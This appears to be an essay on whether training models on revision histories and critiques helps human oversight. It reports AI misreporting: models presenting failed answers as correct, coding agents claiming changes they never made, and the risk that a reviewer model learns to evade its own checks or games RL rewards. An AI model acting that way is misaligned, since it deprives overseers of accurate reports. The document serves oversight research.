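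The weak-grader experiment partly answers the objection, because its result is what we would hope to see if the two outputs are separate. Confessions have another limit, which better training might not remove. In a confession, the model reports on its compliance with instructions, and Barak and colleagues point out that this may not reveal problems nobody thought to ask about.

### When training rewards only the answer

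Most reinforcement learning on maths and code gives no reward for admitting failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested how such training affects admissions. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples that included admissions of failure, then used reinforcement learning to improve its answers to the number puzzle Countdown. They repeated the reinforcement learning 20 times, changing only the random choices involved.

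All 20 models ended up with similar ability, solving between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. On average, training hardly changed this share, which was 68% before and 63% after. Ten models ended above the starting point and ten below. When a model didn't admit a failure, it either said nothing about it or presented the wrong answer as correct.

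Very small differences were enough to cause the spread. In one test, Feng and colleagues saved a model halfway through training and resumed from that point ten times. The final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%, although that was the widest range in eight such tests.

The instability doesn't seem specific to admissions. The researchers also taught the model to write "Thanks for the question" in some of its answers, with no rule about when. After reinforcement learning, the phrase appeared in anywhere from 0 to 90% of answers. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Behaviour that doesn't affect the reward can become more or less frequent during training, but a clear rule seems to keep it stable.

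The model admitted failure at a much more consistent rate when the researchers penalised it for moving away from its starting behaviour on failed answers. The penalty made the small model worse at the puzzles but made a 7-billion-parameter model slightly better. Most of these experiments used small models. A 32-billion-parameter model also varied widely in how often it admitted failure, but its puzzle scores varied a good deal too.

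Developers who train on revision histories usually do so in midtraining, before a long stage of reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests. Even if the histories taught a model to acknowledge mistakes, the later stage could strengthen or remove that habit more or less by chance. A single pair of models, one trained with the histories and one without, could easily differ by 50 points for reasons unrelated to the data. Testing the effect of the histories on acknowledgment would therefore require repeating the later training several times for each kind of model.

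## What revision training offers to scalable oversight

Revision training could help people who supervise AI work in three ways. A model that repairs its own work leaves them fewer errors to find. A readable revision history may be easier to check than a finished product. A model that has learned to revise may also be able to point out faults to the person judging the work. All three benefits are plausible, but most of the evidence comes from models not trained on revision histories.

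### Fewer errors, but harder ones

SCoRe gives a rough idea of the first benefit. Its model got 200 of 500 competition maths problems wrong before revising its answers and 178 wrong afterwards, so someone checking every answer would have 22 fewer errors to catch.

Models that are only asked to review their work often achieve less. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that, on questions with definite answers, models were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one, so they had some ability to detect errors. Yet reviewing lowered the accuracy of four models by 1 to 2 points. Even when the answer key guided the revisions, accuracy rose by only 2.6 to 6.4 points, equivalent to fixing a tenth to a third of the wrong answers.

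In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy didn't improve significantly. It made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair. A reviewer from a different model family made 2.3 and produced the only significant gain in accuracy.

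Even when self-repair works, a model can only deliberately repair the errors it detects, and the ones it leaves may also be the hardest for people to see. Suppose that errors come in several kinds. If nₖ is the number of errors of kind k, rₖ the share the model repairs and sₖ the share of the rest that the supervisor catches, then

errors missed = Σₖ nₖ (1 − rₖ)(1 − sₖ)

Suppose a model makes 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones. The supervisor catches 70% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, and the model repairs 75% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones.

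| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the model | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Missed if only the supervisor checks | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Left after the model's repairs | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Missed after the repairs and the supervisor's check | 6 | 14.4 | 20.4 |

The model's repairs are worth having because they reduce the number of errors the supervisor misses by 49%. But they reduce the number the supervisor finds by 71%, from 60 to about 18, so a supervisor who judged the work by the errors they found would overestimate the improvement. If the supervisor stopped checking because the work looked clean, 38 errors would get through, almost as many as got through before the model made repairs.

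Some evidence suggests that a better model's remaining errors are harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the most accurate of three older models got 94% of its answers right but corrected only 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% and 29.1% for the weaker two. The most accurate model made few errors, though, so its correction rate is imprecise.

An error that is hard for a model to catch may be easier for a person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI system and paid raters check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the raters' majority vote was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the raters' fell only to 71.3%.

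Correcting an error also tends to take more than one participant. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) logs who made, caught and fixed each error when a person and several AI agents ran X-ray experiments together. One participant did all three in only 7% to 13% of corrections. The log covers only errors that somebody caught, so it can't show how many the whole team missed.

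### Splitting a large change into readable steps

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, cite a report by Google that AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026, with engineers reviewing the output. Agents often produce large patches that mix several purposes, so a reviewer has to work out which edits belong together. The researchers' method, RucTangle, reorganises a finished patch into small commits:

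1. An agent groups the changes by purpose, puts the groups in order and writes a message for each.
2. A program applies the commits one at a time. After each, it checks that the project's tests can still load.
3. If a check fails, the program tries a different order. If that doesn't work, the agent gets up to two chances to regroup the changes. As a last resort, the program merges neighbouring commits until the code runs.

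In a simplified example, a patch changes how much a program logs and also switches its default backend (the component that does the underlying work) from `local` to `sqlite`. The switch takes two edits: one replaces `local` with `sqlite` in the list of available backends, and the other selects `sqlite` as the default. If these edits are in separate commits, in either order, the program crashes after the first one because its default backend isn't in the list. The two edits therefore belong in one commit, while the logging change can have its own.

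If every version runs, Git can search the history for the commit that broke a test. It tests a version near the middle, discards the half that can't contain the cause, and repeats, so searching eight commits takes about three tests.

RucTangle produced a runnable history for all 131 patches in the first experiment, with a median of eight commits. Four other methods left at least one broken version in 21% to 37% of their histories. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues took patches in which an agent had broken something that used to work and asked other agents to repair them, with and without RucTangle's history. A repair counted as successful only if it fixed every original failure and broke nothing else.

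| Repairing model | Successful, no history | Successful, with history | All original failures fixed, no history | All original failures fixed, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% | 32.8% | 39.7% |
| Nemotron | 30.8% | 36.0% | 41.2% | 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% | 72.0% | 79.3% |
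| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% | 70.7% | 79.3% |

The first two models made three attempts at each of 453 patches, and the other four made one attempt at each of 150. All six fixed the original failures more often when they had the history, but five of them also broke other things more often, so only four completed more repairs successfully overall.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from a readable history. The agents using RucTangle's history were also told which commit Git's search identified as the likely cause. Histories from two other methods, which came without this pointer, raised success by an average of 4.5% and 6.1% in relative terms for the first two models, compared with 16.6% for RucTangle. The pointer may therefore account for much of the gain, though the histories also differed.

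Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether the histories help human reviewers, and earlier experiments with people gave mixed results. In a study by Tao and Kim, which Jiang and colleagues cite, participants answered questions about a mixed change more accurately when they saw it in separate parts. But *The Effects of Change Decomposition on Code Review* (di Biase, Bruntink and van Deursen, 2018) found that splitting changes reduced false alarms without helping reviewers find more defects or understand the reasons for a change. Fewer false alarms save a supervisor time but don't reduce the number of errors missed.

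### Explanations written afterwards

Generated notes in a revision history can also mislead a model. In one of the repair tasks, an agent had wrongly deleted code that added line breaks to a help page. RucTangle's message for that commit described the line breaks as "redundant". A Qwen model found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, but kept returning to the message and ran out of steps without changing anything. On its second attempt, it expressed similar doubts but restored the code.

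Describing a change is much easier than explaining it. In *Edisum*, Šakota, Johnson and colleagues (2024) had two people read the summaries of 100 Wikipedia edits. About 80% of the summaries described what had changed, but only 30% to 40% gave a reason, and about 35% were misleading, usually because they were vague or covered only part of the edit. Both readers thought a model could infer the reason from the diff alone in only 8% of cases, and at least one thought so in 28%.

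The researchers then trained a small model to write edit summaries, using examples written by GPT-3.5. They told GPT-3.5 to describe only what changed, because the reason for an edit was often too hard to infer. People rated the small model's summaries about as highly as those of human editors, and rated GPT-4's higher than both. Human editors were still better at giving reasons. In a closer look at summaries that people had chosen as best, 70% of the editors' gave a correct reason, compared with 36% of GPT-4's.

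A model that sees only the diff of an edit replacing 1945 with 1949 can truthfully write "changed year of death", but if it writes "obituary gives 1949", it has invented the evidence. PEER's explanations carry a similar risk because a model also writes them after the edit.

Coding agents usually describe their changes accurately. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. Rates for individual agents ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among 432 descriptions that people judged at least partly wrong, the most common fault was claiming a change the agent never made (45%).

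The 1.7% is a rough estimate from an automatic score that detected 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample. About a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were false alarms. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that agents' descriptions generally fit their edits. But it measures similarity in meaning, and a description can closely match the code while giving a false reason for the change. The message about "redundant" line breaks would probably pass such a test.

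Even an accurate set of commits may not show how an agent worked. Suppose an agent writes `results // per_page + 1` for the page-count function, notices the empty page at 40 results, and then writes the correct formula. RucTangle starts from the finished patch, so its history would contain only the correct formula. That is enough to check the code, but a supervisor who wants to know what the agent tried, or whether it did something it shouldn't have, needs the original log. Jiang and colleagues suggest linking selected actions and test results from such logs to the commits, and keeping an agent's explanations separate from what it verifiably did.

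### What a model can tell and what it can explain

A commit message such as "Fix page count, which dropped the last page" is a short critique of the old code. A model that learns to predict the message from the old code alone is therefore learning to criticise. The best-known critic models learned from critiques written to train them, not from commit messages, but they show what a skilled critic could offer.

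In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) distinguished between generation (producing an answer), discrimination (telling whether an answer is flawed), and critique (describing the flaw so that a person can check it). They measured all three abilities on the same scale by having a model write two answers to each question and comparing ways to choose between them.

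Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and writes two independent answers to each of 100 questions. On average, both answers are right for 36 questions, both are wrong for 16, and exactly one is right for 48. Choosing between the two answers affects accuracy only on those 48 questions.

| How the answer is chosen | Right choices in the 48 mixed pairs | Right answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| At random (generation) | 24 | 60 |
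| By the model's own judgement (discrimination) | 36 | 72 |
| By critiques that a person has checked | 30 | 66 |

Here discrimination beats generation by 12 points and critique beats generation by 6, which leaves a 6-point gap between discrimination and critique. In the cases that make up this gap, the model can tell which answer is worse but can't give a person a convincing reason. This is the most important gap for oversight, because people can't act on a judgement they can't check.

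In the experiments, discrimination beat critique on summaries and a logic task, while critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. On the summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models grew larger, which suggests that scale alone won't make models explain everything they can detect. However, the gap may partly reflect shortcuts. For instance, a model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that a summary is flawed without noticing any particular flaw.

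The critiques still helped people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues asked some writers to hide a flaw in a summary, and reviewers found it 27% of the time unaided and 45% with the model's critiques. As models got larger, their summaries became harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise them improved faster.

### CriticGPT and its successor

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presented CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that reviews code. Most of its training data came from contractors who inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as though they had found it in review. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and reinforcement learning trained the model to write critiques they would rank highly. Each edit resembles a bug-fix commit in reverse, since a person adds the bug and writes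 the note that would normally accompany the fix.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent around 50 minutes on each review. When ChatGPT had made the bugs itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and made fewer false claims than the model alone.

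The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked a person to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's effect, since the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and a confident critique can persuade people of a fault that isn't there. But it does show that ordinary human review misses real errors.

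OpenAI has since built a reviewer for everyday use, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. It can search the whole repository and run code, while CriticGPT saw only a short answer. The developers accepted that it would miss a few more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. If P is the chance that a comment is correct, its expected value is

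P × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment on a bug that would waste an hour is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 10 minutes, the comment needs more than a 75% chance.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. In a separate test with known bugs, it also found a larger share of the bugs when the code was written by humans.

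The writer and reviewer are the same underlying model, so a separate review may avoid the blind spot Tsui measured but can't supply knowledge the model lacks. So far, Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, and they monitor whether the model learns to evade its own checks.

A critic can help a model that is more capable than it is. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter critic improved the answers of a 72-billion-parameter model, though it improved smaller models' answers more. This is encouraging for supervisors who trust a small model more than a large one.

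Adding more AI critics may help less than expected because their criticisms overlap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists judge reviews of papers from Nature journals, and found that AI reviewers made correct, well-supported points that human reviewers had missed. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI hardly reduced the variety of criticisms, but an all-AI panel would repeat the same criticisms much more.

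### When people rely on the critic

A good critic can still make people worse at judging if they trust it too much. Jain and colleagues gave raters different amounts of help with the sentences their AI was least confident about. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters when the AI was right but made them significantly worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall.

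The best combination accepted the AI's confident judgements and left the rest to raters who saw only the evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Confirmation bias*. In two studies, people judged answers from a model that they knew was usually right, and none of the simple oversight methods tested had an overall advantage. The researchers also reanalysed earlier, more positive results and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

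These results suggest that a critic should give people something they can check instead of a verdict. For the page-count function, it could report that 40 results produce an empty fifth page, rather than warn that the function is probably wrong. Reviewers' comments and linked issues in revision histories contain many such failing cases, which is a good reason to keep those comments and issues when filtering.

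### Recording researchers' drafts

One proposal would apply revision training to oversight research. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would record how they work so that later models could learn from it. The simplest source is the version history of shared documents. A model could read a half-finished draft, including colleagues' comments, and predict what the author would add or delete next. Researchers could also record their screens, keystrokes and meetings, or explain their thinking aloud. One researcher estimated that explaining their thinking aloud would make the work take 10% to 20% longer.

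The proposal argues that a model trained to imitate a human process is less likely to game its training than one trained to optimise a reward. Reinforcement learning can favour tricks that the designers didn't foresee, but a model that learns to predict a researcher's next edit gets no credit for a trick unless researchers use it too. If some reinforcement learning is still necessary, the proposal is to train the model as far as possible through imitation first, so that it has less opportunity to learn to exploit the reward.

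This reasoning is sound for a model trained only by imitation. It is weaker for current models because later reinforcement learning may change the habits they learned by imitation, as it changed how often models admitted failure in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. No published experiment seems to have tested whether learning from recorded drafts makes a model less likely to game a later reward.

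The proposal accepts that a model trained by imitation would probably level off at or below human skill, but argues that many fast copies could still do far more research than people can. The copies would help with work that people know how to do but don't have time for. They would help less with judging work that no person could have produced, which is where supervisors will need the most help.

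Recording also puts privacy at risk, since a leak could expose unpublished research, private conversations or methods that would also make AI systems more capable. Constant recording could put people off joining the field, as keystroke logging seems to have discouraged participants in *ScholaWrite*. The proposal therefore recommends that taking part be voluntary, that few people have access, and that researchers control when anyone may use their data.

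A more basic problem is that drafts record only the errors somebody caught. An error that reviewers miss stays in the final version, as if a careful researcher had read the passage and found nothing to fix. A model that imitates the researcher will learn to leave such errors in too. The experiments with critics suggest that reviewers would often miss errors, since unaided reviewers found only 27% of the hidden flaws in summaries.

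A small collection of drafts might therefore be more useful for testing critics than for training them. A developer could show a critic a draft from just before the researcher found a mistake, and see whether the critic finds it too. If researchers also marked mistakes that were found only after publication, the test would include mistakes that every reviewer had missed.
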